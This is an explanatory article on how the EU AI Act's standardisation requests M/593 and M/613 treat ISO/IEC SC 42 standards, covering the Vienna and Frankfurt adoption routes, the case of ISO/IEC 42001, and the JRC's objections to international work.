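# International standards in the EU's AI standardisation request M/593: the role of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42

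## What did request M/593 say about international standards?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest technical rules apply to high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Articles 9 to 15 require these systems to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, transparency, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to run a quality management system.

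The legislators kept these rules general and left the technical detail to standards. The process starts with a standardisation request, a European Commission decision asking European standards bodies to draft standards that support EU law or policy. The bodies may refuse. The legal basis for the request is Article 10 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). A standard that the bodies write at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law is called a harmonised standard. The Commission then reviews the text, as it explained to the European Ombudsman, and if the result is positive it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU, a step called citation. Under Article 40(1) of the Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a system built to a cited standard has a presumption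 of conformity, which means that authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Europe has three recognised standards bodies: CENELEC for electrotechnology, ETSI for telecommunications and CEN for most other fields. CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Their worldwide counterparts are ISO and IEC, whose joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has an AI subcommittee called SC 42. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), SC 42 has been developing AI standards since 2018, many of them on subjects the Commission later included in its request. JTC 21's terms of reference, which appear in iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* catalogue entry, include considering the adoption of international standards and mention SC 42 by name. JTC 21 therefore had finished and unfinished international texts to draw on when the Commission's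 request arrived, and the wording of the request affected how freely it could use them.

### A request ahead of its law

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and issued a draft request on 20 May 2022, while the Act was still a proposal, so that standards would exist once it applied. A CEN-CENELEC notice put that date at the turn of 2024 to 2025. A later draft, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), dates from 5 December 2022 and gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 January 2025. The final decision of 22 May 2023, the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), is filed by standards bodies as M/593. It moved the deadline to 30 April 2025 and was due to expire on 28 February 2026.

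The two annexes to the decision, the European Commission's *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), list ten subjects: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, transparency and information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management (including monitoring after a product goes on sale), and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system or a provider against the requirements).

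Parliament and Council were still negotiating the AI Act when the Commission issued M/593. According to European Sources Online, Parliament settled its position only on 14 June 2023, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The Commission could not yet ask for harmonised standards because there was no law for them to support, so it asked for European standards in support of EU policy on AI. JTC 21 could start work, but the presumption of conformity would require another decision. In Annex II, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to bear in mind that a request for harmonised standards might follow.

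### How the wording changed

The Commission put most of its remarks about ISO and IEC in recitals, which give the reasons for an EU decision. The articles, and any annex that an article makes binding, lay down what the addressee must do. Courts read articles in the light of recitals, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. This section compares three versions of the Commission's position: the December 2022 draft, M/593, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), or M/613, which replaced M/593.

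| Subject | Draft, December 2022 | M/593, May 2023 | M/613, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting ISO/IEC standards | Permission, on condition of adaptation to EU law (recital 7) | Permission (recital 8) | Permission, on condition of compatibility with the Act (recital 16) |
| Cooperating with ISO and IEC | Expectation, where international work is missing or inadequate (recital 7) | Permission, on condition that the results fully match European values and specificities (recital 8) | General support (recital 16) |
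| Considering international work | No general rule | Qualified duty (Annex II, binding) | Qualified duty (Annex II, binding) |
| Using international terminology | Duty, as far as possible (Annex II, binding once adopted) | Duty, as far as possible (Annex II, binding) | Duty, as far as possible, on condition that the terms fit the Act (Annex II, binding) |

The December draft was the most favourable to joint work with ISO/IEC. In recital 7, the European Commission allowed CEN and CENELEC to adopt certain ISO/IEC standards under their cooperation agreements (the Vienna agreement with ISO and the Frankfurt agreement with IEC), provided that they adapted the standards to EU law. It also expected them to cooperate with ISO/IEC where international work did not exist or was not "sufficient or adequate" for the request. Read literally, this meant working with SC 42 to fill gaps in its standards.

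*Explainability in AI Policies*, published in April 2023, describes CEN and CENELEC as free to develop their own standards or to adopt ISO/IEC standards as sufficient for the request. The December draft was already stricter, since it made adaptation a condition of using ISO/IEC standards.

In M/593, the Commission dropped the draft's expectation of cooperation with international standards bodies. Recital 8 keeps the draft's opening, on how international standards help trade and a shared idea of trustworthy AI. It also keeps the permission to adopt certain ISO/IEC standards, but without the clause on adaptation. In a new sentence, the Commission calls the requested standards strategically important for the Union. CEN and CENELEC *may* now arrange cooperation with ISO, IEC or other international bodies, but only if they make sure that the resulting European standards fully match European values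 and specificities. André, a Commission official, took much the same position in a slide deck of early 2024, *Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, which listed existing international work as a resource for JTC 21, without prejudice to "full alignment of standards with EU values and specificities".

Article 1 of M/593 requires every requested standard to meet Annex II, wherever its text comes from. An ISO/IEC standard that fell short of the annex would therefore have needed changes or additions even without the adaptation clause. The shift in tone is harder to interpret. "Strategic importance" suggests that the Commission wanted more control over the content, but it also removed the Union's "digital sovereignty", which the December draft had named as a policy objective, from the final text.

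### The duty in Annex II

Annex II of M/593 imposes a duty to consider international standards, although the recitals do not. Section 1 of the annex requires the requested standards to take international standardisation efforts into account, so far as appropriate and without prejudice to the rest of the annex, EU values and fundamental rights. The German text, which is authentic alongside the English and French, uses "sind … zu berücksichtigen", a construction that expresses an obligation. The European Commission used "shall" when it carried the sentence over into its English draft of January 2025. The sentence is binding because the second paragraph of Article 1 requires the standards to meet Annex II. The December draft had no such sentence. Between December and May, the Commission made the recital less favourable to international work but added a binding rule to take that work into account.

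M/593 required JTC 21 to look at what SC 42 and others were doing, but not to adopt any of their standards. The word "efforts" is wide enough to cover drafts as well as published standards. "So far as appropriate" left the committee to judge what was usable, and if an ISO/IEC text conflicted with Annex II, the annex prevailed. JTC 21 could therefore study an SC 42 standard, find it unsuitable and write its own, and still comply with M/593. In late 2025, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 15 published standards in JTC 21's programme, a mixture of European texts and ISO/IEC standards that CEN and CENELEC had formally adopted.

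The Commission also gave itself little means of checking how CEN and CENELEC had dealt with the work of ISO and IEC. Articles 2 and 3 of M/593 required them to set out in their work programme, and again in half-yearly reports, how they had dealt with ETSI's work, with EU law on fundamental rights and data protection, and with the participation of smaller companies and civil society, but included no matching item for ISO and IEC. The Commission also seems unlikely to withhold citation from an otherwise sound standard because its drafters had paid too little attention to SC 42. Shrishak (2023), a campaigner at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), noted a similar gap in another part of the request. *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request* welcomed the recital that gives the public interest a prominent role, but found it unclear how the Commission would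 check that the standards bodies had upheld it.

The Commission was firmer about terminology. It required all the standards to use one set of terms, and any supporting specification on terminology to build "so weit wie möglich" (as far as possible) on international terms, particularly those in international standards. This is stricter than "so far as appropriate" because a drafter can depart from an international definition only if something prevents its use, not merely because they prefer another. The December draft had the same rule in a footnote to its Annex II.

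### Article 40(3) of the AI Act

In 2024 the legislators included a provision on international standards in the Act itself. Article 40(3), in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists aims that the participants in the standardisation process "shall seek to" pursue. One is to contribute to global cooperation on standardisation, which includes taking into account existing international AI standards that are consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests. Most of the aims concern other matters, such as investment and innovation, legal certainty, the competitiveness of the EU market and a balanced representation of interests.

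This provision is operative and therefore binding, but the wording "shall seek to" means it requires effort rather than a particular result. It applies to everyone who takes part, from CEN to a company's delegate on a drafting group.

Article 40(3) of the AI Act is narrower than Annex II of M/593 in two ways. First, it refers to *existing* international standards, while the annex refers to international efforts. On a strict reading, this excludes SC 42's unfinished drafts. Second, the article's duty does not cover standards that conflict with EU values, whereas M/593 required JTC 21 to consider international work in general and let EU values prevail in any conflict. This second difference may be small in practice, since a committee can hardly tell whether a standard is consistent with EU values without reading it. The Act also adds the Union's "interests" to the test. This term is looser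 than "values" or "rights" and could be used to justify a European text on economic grounds alone, though nothing in the article requires that reading.

### Why M/613 replaced M/593

The final Act left M/593 out of date. The request still referred to the proposal for the Act, asked for European standards where the Act needed harmonised ones, and had an annex that followed an earlier text of the law. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC also told the Commission that the work was significantly delayed. The Commission accepted that the matters were technically complex and new and that the drafters needed more time.

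The Commission at first planned only to amend M/593. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), dated 14 January, would have changed the dates, replaced "European standards" with "harmonised standards" and inserted a new Annex II. By June the amendments were so extensive that, for clarity, the Commission repealed M/593 and issued M/613 in its place. M/613 kept the same ten subjects but required CEN and CENELEC to report every three months instead of every six. It runs until 28 February 2027.

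The new deadline was 31 August 2025, which the Commission had already chosen in January. It kept that date although it adopted the decision only on 23 June, which left CEN and CENELEC about ten weeks. They missed the deadline, and in mid-October their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. The same notice describes M/613 as an "Amendment" of M/593, which is legally wrong but fits how JTC 21 experienced the change, as a continuation of the same projects. The European Commission later wrote on its question-and-answer page that it expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first harmonised standards in 2026.

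Legislators have since postponed the rules that the standards are to support, by amending the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

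### The condition in M/613

M/613 has two recitals on international standards. Recital 15 restates Article 40(3), replacing "the participants" with CEN and CENELEC. Recital 16, which matters more, allows CEN and CENELEC to base harmonised standards wholly or partly on ISO or IEC standards, in line with established practice. However, the European Commission adds that standards for the AI Act should not be based on them "unless compatibility with the purpose and approach of that Regulation can be ensured". Compatibility means, in particular, consistency with the Act's definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations, and with Union values and principles.

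The European Commission's January draft was milder, saying that the conditions for using ISO/IEC standards "include" compatibility with the Act's purpose and approach. The June wording is logically no stricter, because "only if compatible" and "not unless compatible" exclude the same texts, and "include" even left room for further conditions. But the emphasis changed. M/613 contains a presumption against international standards in AI, which anyone who wants to use one has to rebut. M/593 had nothing as strong. Its nearest equivalent, the demand for a full match with European values and specificities, applied to cooperation and not to the adoption of texts.

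Recital 16 forbids nothing on its own, because it is a recital and uses the word "should". The binding version of the test is in Annex II, where the Commission required that a harmonised standard not contradict the Act's definitions, purpose or scope. An ISO/IEC text that defines a term in a way that contradicts the Act fails that test.

The same annex repeats the duty from M/593 almost word for word. The standards "shall take international standardisation efforts into account, to the extent appropriate", subject to the same reservations. The requirement on terminology changed more between 2023 and 2025. CEN and CENELEC must still build on international terms as much as possible, but M/613 adds that those terms must be in line with the Act's purpose, definitions and requirements and with Union values. The Commission could hardly have set that condition in 2023, because the Act did not yet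 have final definitions to compare with SC 42's vocabulary.

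## How does an ISO/IEC standard become a European standard?

M/613 allows CEN and CENELEC to use ISO and IEC texts in line with established practice, which rests on two cooperation agreements much older than the AI Act. CEN works with ISO under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC works with IEC under the Frankfurt Agreement. Both allow identical adoption, in which a European body adopts an international standard without changing its text. JTC 21 has done this with several SC 42 standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems. Adoption makes the text a European standard, but it does not give users a presumption of conformity with the Act.

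### The Vienna Agreement

The Vienna Agreement dates from June 1991, and the shorter version that ISO and CEN (2001) later agreed still applies. It gives priority to international standards, so that experts do the work and reach consensus only once. But the parties also accepted that Europe's single market may need standards that nobody has asked for internationally, or may need some standards sooner. Moving work from CEN to ISO is therefore "the preferred route but is not automatic", and a party that does not get the results it expected may proceed separately. JTC 21 can reject an SC 42 text and write its own without breaking any agreement with ISO.

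The detailed rules are in guidelines that ISO and CEN revised in April 2026. According to CEN and ISO's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026), a set of training slides, ISO leads a joint project by default. CEN may lead only if a simple majority of the ISO committee's participating members from outside CEN agree. The previous edition of the guidelines, ISO and CEN's *Guidelines for the implementation of the Agreement on Technical Cooperation* (2016), accepted a Commission standardisation request as a legitimate reason for CEN to lead, but did not oblige ISO to hand over the work. In a joint project between SC 42 and JTC 21, the majority rule would let SC 42's participating members from outside CEN decide whether CEN could lead the drafting of a standard for an EU law.

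In a joint project, the lead committee writes the draft and both organisations vote on it at the same time. The main ballot, which CEN calls the enquiry, lasts twelve weeks. If the text needs a final ballot, called the formal vote, that takes another eight weeks. A text that passes in both organisations is published as an ISO standard and as an identical EN ISO standard. If only one approves it, the two consult. Under the 2016 guidelines, if they reached no compromise, the approving organisation would probably publish alone. National bodies that belong to both organisations vote in both ballots, and the 2016 guidelines required a body that voted differently in the two to give a detailed technical justification.

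Standards that ISO has already published can take a simpler route. The CEN committee proposes a new project and puts the finished text to an enquiry, and if the result is positive, it skips the formal vote. CEN and ISO prefer adoption without changes. If CEN needs changes, they recommend revising the standard together. CEN may publish a modified version only if that is impossible. The modified version must explain the changes and carry a different number. Such versions make up only 0.17% of CEN's standards, while EN ISO standards make up 35%.

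### The Frankfurt Agreement

The presidents of IEC and CENELEC signed the Frankfurt Agreement on 14 October 2016. It replaced the Dresden Agreement of 1996, which had replaced the Lugano Agreement of 1991. The text, which CENELEC (2016) published as its Guide 13, favours international work more strongly than the Vienna Agreement does. CENELEC must offer new projects to IEC unless they are incompatible with its stakeholders' needs, but it may complete the work itself if IEC falls behind the agreed plan.

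Parallel voting is also automatic. When IEC puts a draft standard to a vote, CENELEC's members vote on it too, unless the draft comes from a committee on a list of exemptions. The committees need no special agreement for this, according to *Cooperation between the international and European standards organizations* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

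CENELEC can also attach "common modifications" to an IEC standard, which add to, change or delete parts of the text for Europe. The agreement gives alignment with EU regulation as an example of when it might do so. If IEC approves a text and CENELEC rejects it, IEC still publishes it. CENELEC can then draft modifications or, according to its *European Standards (EN IEC)*, decide not to publish a European version. A country may have good reason to vote yes in IEC and no in CENELEC, because an IEC standard is only a recommendation, whereas every CENELEC member must implement a European standard unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

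### Which agreement applies to SC 42 and JTC 21?

SC 42 and JTC 21 are both joint committees. Neither agreement mentions joint committees, so it is unclear from the texts alone which rules apply. The European Commission cites "the Vienna agreements" on its question-and-answer page as an example of how international standards enter the European system.

The European editions of ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 42001 came out 11 and 27 months after the international ones, respectively, which suggests that JTC 21 has followed the Vienna route for published standards. Under the Frankfurt rule on automatic voting, European members would have voted on the drafts at the same time as everyone else.

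### An identical adoption: EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023

ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms and explains basic concepts such as supervised learning and neural networks. SC 42's parent committee published it in July 2022. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Information technology* (2023), CEN approved the European edition on 26 June 2023 and made it available two days later.

In the European edition of ISO/IEC 22989:2022, CEN and CENELEC added only a title page, a short foreword and an endorsement notice, which records that they approved the text "without any modification". The original ISO/IEC document follows, with its own cover and page numbers.

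Under the foreword, which sets out the standard's legal effect, the standards bodies of 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, had until December 2023 to give the text the status of a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This duty applies to the standards bodies, and companies remain free to ignore the standard.

### ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, but the European project began only on 4 September 2025, according to the project record from DIN, the German standards body (*Informationstechnik*, 2025).

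The enquiry opened on 20 November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Information technology*, and closed in Germany exactly twelve weeks later, on 12 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). CEN's *Information technology* (2026) dates the finished standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, to 18 March 2026. The five weeks in between were too short for an eight-week formal vote, so CEN and CENELEC almost certainly skipped the vote, as the Vienna rules allow. CEN (2026) lists the standard among its 125 publications for March.

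National editions followed quickly:

- The British edition came out on 25 March 2026, according to the reseller page en-standard.eu's *Information Technology. Artificial Intelligence. Management System* (2026).
- The Estonian edition took effect on 1 April, according to EVS's *Information technology* (2026).
- The Irish edition appeared on 2 April, according to NSAI's *Information technology* (2026).
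- The Spanish edition appeared on 8 April, according to UNE's *Information technology* (2026).
- The German translation appeared in August, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2026).

The year in the new number can mislead buyers into thinking the standard has changed. *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), a product page from the British standards body BSI, says the new version has no technical differences from the 2023 text and explains how customers who bought both by mistake can ask for a refund.

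The table lists these two standards with two other SC 42 texts that have become European standards.

| European standard | Subject | European edition |
|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023 | AI concepts and terminology | June 2023 |
| EN ISO/IEC 23053:2023 | Framework for describing AI systems that use machine learning | June 2023 |
| EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024 | Guidance on managing AI risks | 2024 |
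| EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | AI management systems | March 2026 |

Genorma's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2023) lists the machine learning framework as an identical adoption, with an amendment in preparation. The JTC 21 catalogue on iTeh also includes a quality model for AI systems and a framework for the data life cycle, both of which began as international standards. The next candidate is ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. DIN (2026) published the European draft in August.

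### Why adoption gives no presumption of conformity

Only harmonised standards that the Commission has cited give a presumption of conformity, and adopting an ISO/IEC text unchanged does not by itself make it harmonised or cited. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO/IEC text because their members find it useful, without a request from the Commission or a check against any law.

EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 appears to be such a case. EVS lists "None" for the EU directives or regulations that the standard supports. The Irish catalogue page includes a general warning from NSAI that only cited standards give the presumption. A company certified to EN ISO/IEC 42001 may have good evidence of careful management, but authorities do not have to assume that it meets Article 17 of the Act. The Commission has cited a different standard, EN 18286, for that article.

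In general, an international origin does not prevent a standard from being cited. According to CEN and ISO, 28.5% of the harmonised standards that CEN had offered for citation by the end of March 2026 were identical to ISO standards or based on them.

### The drafting rules in M/613

A harmonised standard for the Act must also follow the drafting rules in Annex II of M/613. An international standard adopted unchanged could break some of these rules, as ISO/IEC 42001 would. CEN and CENELEC could easily fix some of the failures by adding a foreword and annexes, which would leave the ISO/IEC text itself intact. Fixing the others would require changing the wording, and the result would no longer be an identical adoption.

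Every harmonised standard needs an Annex Z that shows which clauses correspond to which requirements of the Act, and which relevant requirements the standard leaves out. The standard must also separate the clauses that are necessary for compliance from the rest, and refer to M/613. None of the four annexes in ISO/IEC 42001 maps its clauses to the Act, and any international standard written without EU law in mind would lack this mapping too. This is easy to fix. In joint projects with ISO, CEN's committee supplies an Annex Z, which stays in the European edition while ISO removes it from its own. But an Annex Z cannot add missing substance to a standard, so if no clause covers a requirement, the annex must list that requirement as not covered.

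The ban on contradicting the Act's definitions is harder to deal with. If a standard merely differs from a definition, the foreword and Annex Z must point out the difference, and Annex Z must state that the Act's definition prevails. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", with a note that the effect can be positive or negative. An unexpected gain could therefore count as a risk under ISO/IEC 42001 but not under the Act.

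The two meanings of "risk" seem to contradict each other, because a company that assessed "risk" in the ISO/IEC sense would be assessing something other than what the Act requires. If so, only a change to the standard's text would fix the problem. The Commission could instead treat the mismatch as a difference, which Annex Z can handle.

The ban also covers the Act's purpose and scope. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help any organisation that provides or uses AI to act responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", whereas the Act protects people from harm by particular systems. Annex II, however, allows a harmonised standard to require its users to apply standards with a different focus, provided that the harmonised standard's foreword and Annex Z declare the difference and instruct users to interpret the provisions in the light of the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such declaration, but a European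 standard that relied on it could include one.

ISO/IEC 42001 does better on normative references, which make the content of another document part of a standard's own requirements. Under Annex II of M/613, these references must be clear and specific, and drafters are to avoid chains in which one standard leads to another and then to a third. ISO/IEC 42001 has only one normative reference, to the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, and this reference looks acceptable. However, it brings in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, including any terms that conflict with the Act.

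Annex II also bars a standard from claiming to cover a legal requirement merely by pointing to another standard. ISO/IEC 42001 makes no claim about EU law, so it does not break this rule, but the rule would limit what an Annex Z could claim for it. According to its introduction, the standard avoids specific guidance on management processes, and organisations can draw on other frameworks and standards for risk management and data quality. The Annex Z could not claim coverage of Articles 9 and 10, which deal with risk management and data, merely by pointing to those documents.

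### Assessment and citation

Most checking takes place before a harmonised standard is published. Staff at the joint CEN-CENELEC management centre check the draft's normative references and its Annex Z. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), they check European-drafted standards once the draft is mature and again before the formal vote, and joint projects with ISO at the committee draft stage. Consultants from EY, the Commission's contractor, assess drafts against the law at several stages.

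In a joint project, a negative assessment at the final stage suspends the vote for up to twelve weeks, and the committees have seven weeks to agree on a response. CEN and ISO recommend revising the draft and having it assessed again. The committees can also remove the link to EU law, separate the European project from the international one, or abandon the work.

These checks work well only while the text can still change. When JTC 21 takes up a standard that ISO and IEC have already published, a consultant can identify problems, but JTC 21 can correct the wording only by giving up identical adoption or waiting for a joint revision.

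The European Commission carries out its own review after a standard is published. It compares the text with the Act, checks under Article 10 of Regulation 1025/2012 whether the text complies with the original request, and uses Annex Z to see which requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 went from adoption to citation in about three months. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation, by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October.

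### Public access to harmonised standards

Standards bodies hold the copyright in their standards and sell copies. The English text of EN ISO/IEC 42001 costs €32.24 from the Estonian body and €82 before tax from the Irish one. The German translation costs at least €161.20.

Harmonised standards are now partly an exception. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P). According to the European Commission's summary in recital 23 of M/613, the Court recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. Without such an interest, the EU regulation on access to documents allows institutions to withhold a document to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property. The Commission concluded that members of the public may request access to the standards written under M/613.

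On this summary, the judgment does not help someone who wants a free copy of EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, because that text is not a harmonised standard. This would change if JTC 21 used an unmodified ISO/IEC text as a harmonised standard. The European and international editions would then have the same content, so disclosing one would in effect disclose the other. ISO and IEC therefore have a commercial reason to be wary of identical adoption in support of EU law, even though it would spread the use of their standards.

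It is unclear from the Commission's summary whether the public interest in disclosure covers an ISO/IEC standard that a harmonised standard only refers to. A company may need the ISO/IEC standard to comply, but its text is not part of the harmonised standard. Copyright rules on reproduction still apply under the access regulation, so a person who obtains a standard from the Commission may read it but does not gain the right to republish it.

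## Why did the Commission find ISO/IEC work insufficient for the AI Act?

The doubts behind recital 16 of M/613 are older than M/613, and the Commission did not set them out in a single decision. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, developed most of the objections in 2023 and 2024, and Commission officials then adopted them. The objections mainly concern ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on managing AI risks. The JRC thought that Europe could use the international work in several other areas.

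### How the assessment developed

The first assessment was fairly favourable. On 17 May 2023, five days before the Commission issued M/593, the JRC published a report by Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*. They checked how far the standards that JTC 21 was considering covered the requirements in the proposed Act. They found that the international standards already covered the requirements in part, and that JTC 21 had planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. They also pointed drafters to other existing standards and suggested additions to the scope of future European ones.

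In May 2023 the comparison could only be provisional. ISO and IEC did not publish ISO/IEC 42001 until that December, and according to André, legislators added the Act's definition of risk, among other elements, during the negotiations.

A year later Josep Soler Garrido, the report's lead author, presented findings on named standards. The occasion was the first webinar of the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act, on 30 May 2024. The Portuguese innovation agency's notice, ANI's *European AI Office Hosts Webinar* (2024), had promised a discussion of whether standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 were sufficient. In the slides, the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), Soler Garrido called the coverage of international standards partial and "often not aligned with the regulation". For ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 he listed four problems:

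- their objectives and terminology, including the definition of risk
- a focus on organisations, with little attention to products
- a focus on guidance, with few requirements
- gaps in their technical coverage of the Act.

The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief of October 2024, expanded on these points and covered all ten subjects of the standardisation request. According to its disclaimer, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily an official position of the Commission.

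The Commission made this argument itself on 8 January 2025. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), a written answer to a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, it described some international standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, as interesting guidance that did not appear appropriate for the Act's specific objectives. It went further in a later reply to the European Ombudsman, signed by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, reporting that it had "ruled" ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard and the Act differ in their concept of risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

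Even this ruling was guidance to the standards bodies, since the Commission decides formally on a standard only when it decides whether to cite it. These documents also come from a small group of people. Soler Garrido, Tatjana Evas and Antoine-Alexandre André contributed to both the 2023 report and the 2024 brief, and Evas gave the legal half of the webinar. The documents' agreement over time is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

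### Two meanings of risk

In the webinar, the European Commission contrasted the two definitions of risk. Article 3(2) of the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, while ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. A company therefore looks only for harm under the Act, but under the ISO definition it considers how far events might differ from what it expects or wants.

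ISO and IEC already had a suitable definition of risk, but SC 42 did not use it in ISO/IEC 42001. Evas noted in the webinar that the Act's definition of risk matches the one in ISO Guide 51, which ISO and IEC wrote for standards that deal with safety. SC 42 built ISO/IEC 42001 on the common structure of ISO's management system standards and took its definition of risk from that family of standards.

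King & Spalding (2024), a law firm that summarised the webinar for clients, called the Act's definition of risk the broader of the two, but it is narrower in one respect because it leaves out gains. Article 3(2) also doesn't specify whose harm counts. Individuals are protected by Article 9, which requires the provider to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act does not define "harm", and the Commission's slides use "injury or damage", a phrase from other EU product laws that fits the harm done by a faulty appliance better than the harm done by a discriminatory decision.

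The conflict comes partly from the definitions, but more from who chooses what to protect. In the AI Act, the legislators made that choice for everyone who must comply, whereas an organisation that applies ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own objectives for AI. The JRC was referring to this when it described a fundamental difference between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals.

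### Products, requirements and modern systems

The JRC also wanted standards to treat AI systems as products and cover them from the first idea to monitoring after sale. For ISO/IEC 42001 certification, an auditor instead assesses the company's management system, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains, and a company with a sound management system can still build a bad product.

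This objection is strong for Articles 9 to 15, which regulate the AI system, but weaker for Article 17, which requires the provider to run an organisational system. Under the checklist that the European Commission uses to review harmonised standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Applied literally, that criterion would rule out almost any quality management standard, including one written for the Act. The JRC asked for the product view to "complement" the organisational one, which seems more workable.

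A standard can support a presumption of conformity only if an authority can check whether a company has followed it. A company cannot fail to comply with a recommendation, so the JRC concluded that documents containing only guidance cannot support the presumption. That excludes ISO/IEC 23894 on its own. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, so the objection to it must be that they are too few or too open to interpretation. In its checklist, the Commission asks for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce.

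The JRC wanted standards to set rules for how providers choose measures such as accuracy thresholds and methods of human oversight, test them and document the evidence. It did not expect a standard to fix one threshold or method for every system. It also warned that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be counterproductive. A good harmonised standard would therefore leave many choices to the provider, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, but require the provider to justify them based on the risks to people.

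The last objection is that existing international standards do not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. The standardisation request leaves out the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, but the standards must still work for high-risk systems that contain such models. The JRC named no standard that fails for this reason. The objection is plausible for technical standards. For example, SC 42's vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, came out four months before ChatGPT. It matters less for management rules, which rarely depend on the type of model. Any European standard will age in the same way.

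### The JRC's verdict on each subject

The JRC's judgement of ISO/IEC work varied a good deal between the ten subjects, and on three of them it gave none.

| Requested subject | JRC's verdict on ISO/IEC work, October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Unfavourable: a "very different approach" to the aims and definition of risk, often centred on organisations |
| Data governance and quality | Unfavourable: several aspects missing, above all measures tied to the risks that the provider has identified |
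| Record keeping | None |
| Transparency | Conditionally favourable: a possible "solid foundation" if the planned ISO/IEC transparency taxonomy covers the Act's elements, including risks to individuals and society |
| Human oversight | None |
| Accuracy | None: a mention of unfinished standards for language and computer vision systems, without naming their drafters |
| Robustness | Partly favourable: early coverage of techniques for some types of system, on which Europe can build |
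| Cybersecurity | Mixed: usable controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security, but a need for new rules on attacks specific to AI |
| Quality management | Mixed: ISO/IEC 42001 not aligned in aims and approach, but with relevant clauses that a new standard could reference |
| Conformity assessment | Favourable: generic principles and guidance in the toolbox of CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment |

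The JRC saw something to build on for half of the subjects. It thought existing security controls would miss attacks such as poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the model, and evasion, in which someone crafts an input to mislead the system. The ISO/IEC 27000 controls mostly protect the computers and networks the AI runs on.

The unfavourable assessments concern risk management and data, and the other subjects depend on risk management. A provider chooses oversight measures, logs and accuracy thresholds based on the risks it has identified. If it has looked for the wrong risks, good technical standards on the other subjects will not correct the mistake.

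### An invented example: a hiring tool

Suppose a company builds and uses an AI tool to screen its own job applicants, a high-risk use under the Act. Ten thousand qualified people apply, 5,000 from each of two groups. The tool wrongly rejects 200 people (4%) in group A and 450 (9%) in group B.

The company hardly notices, because it has 9,350 other qualified applicants for perhaps 100 jobs. If it puts the chance of a successful discrimination claim at 2% and the cost at €200,000, its expected loss is €4,000. A manager who looked only at recruitment targets and the budget could reasonably leave the tool unchanged.

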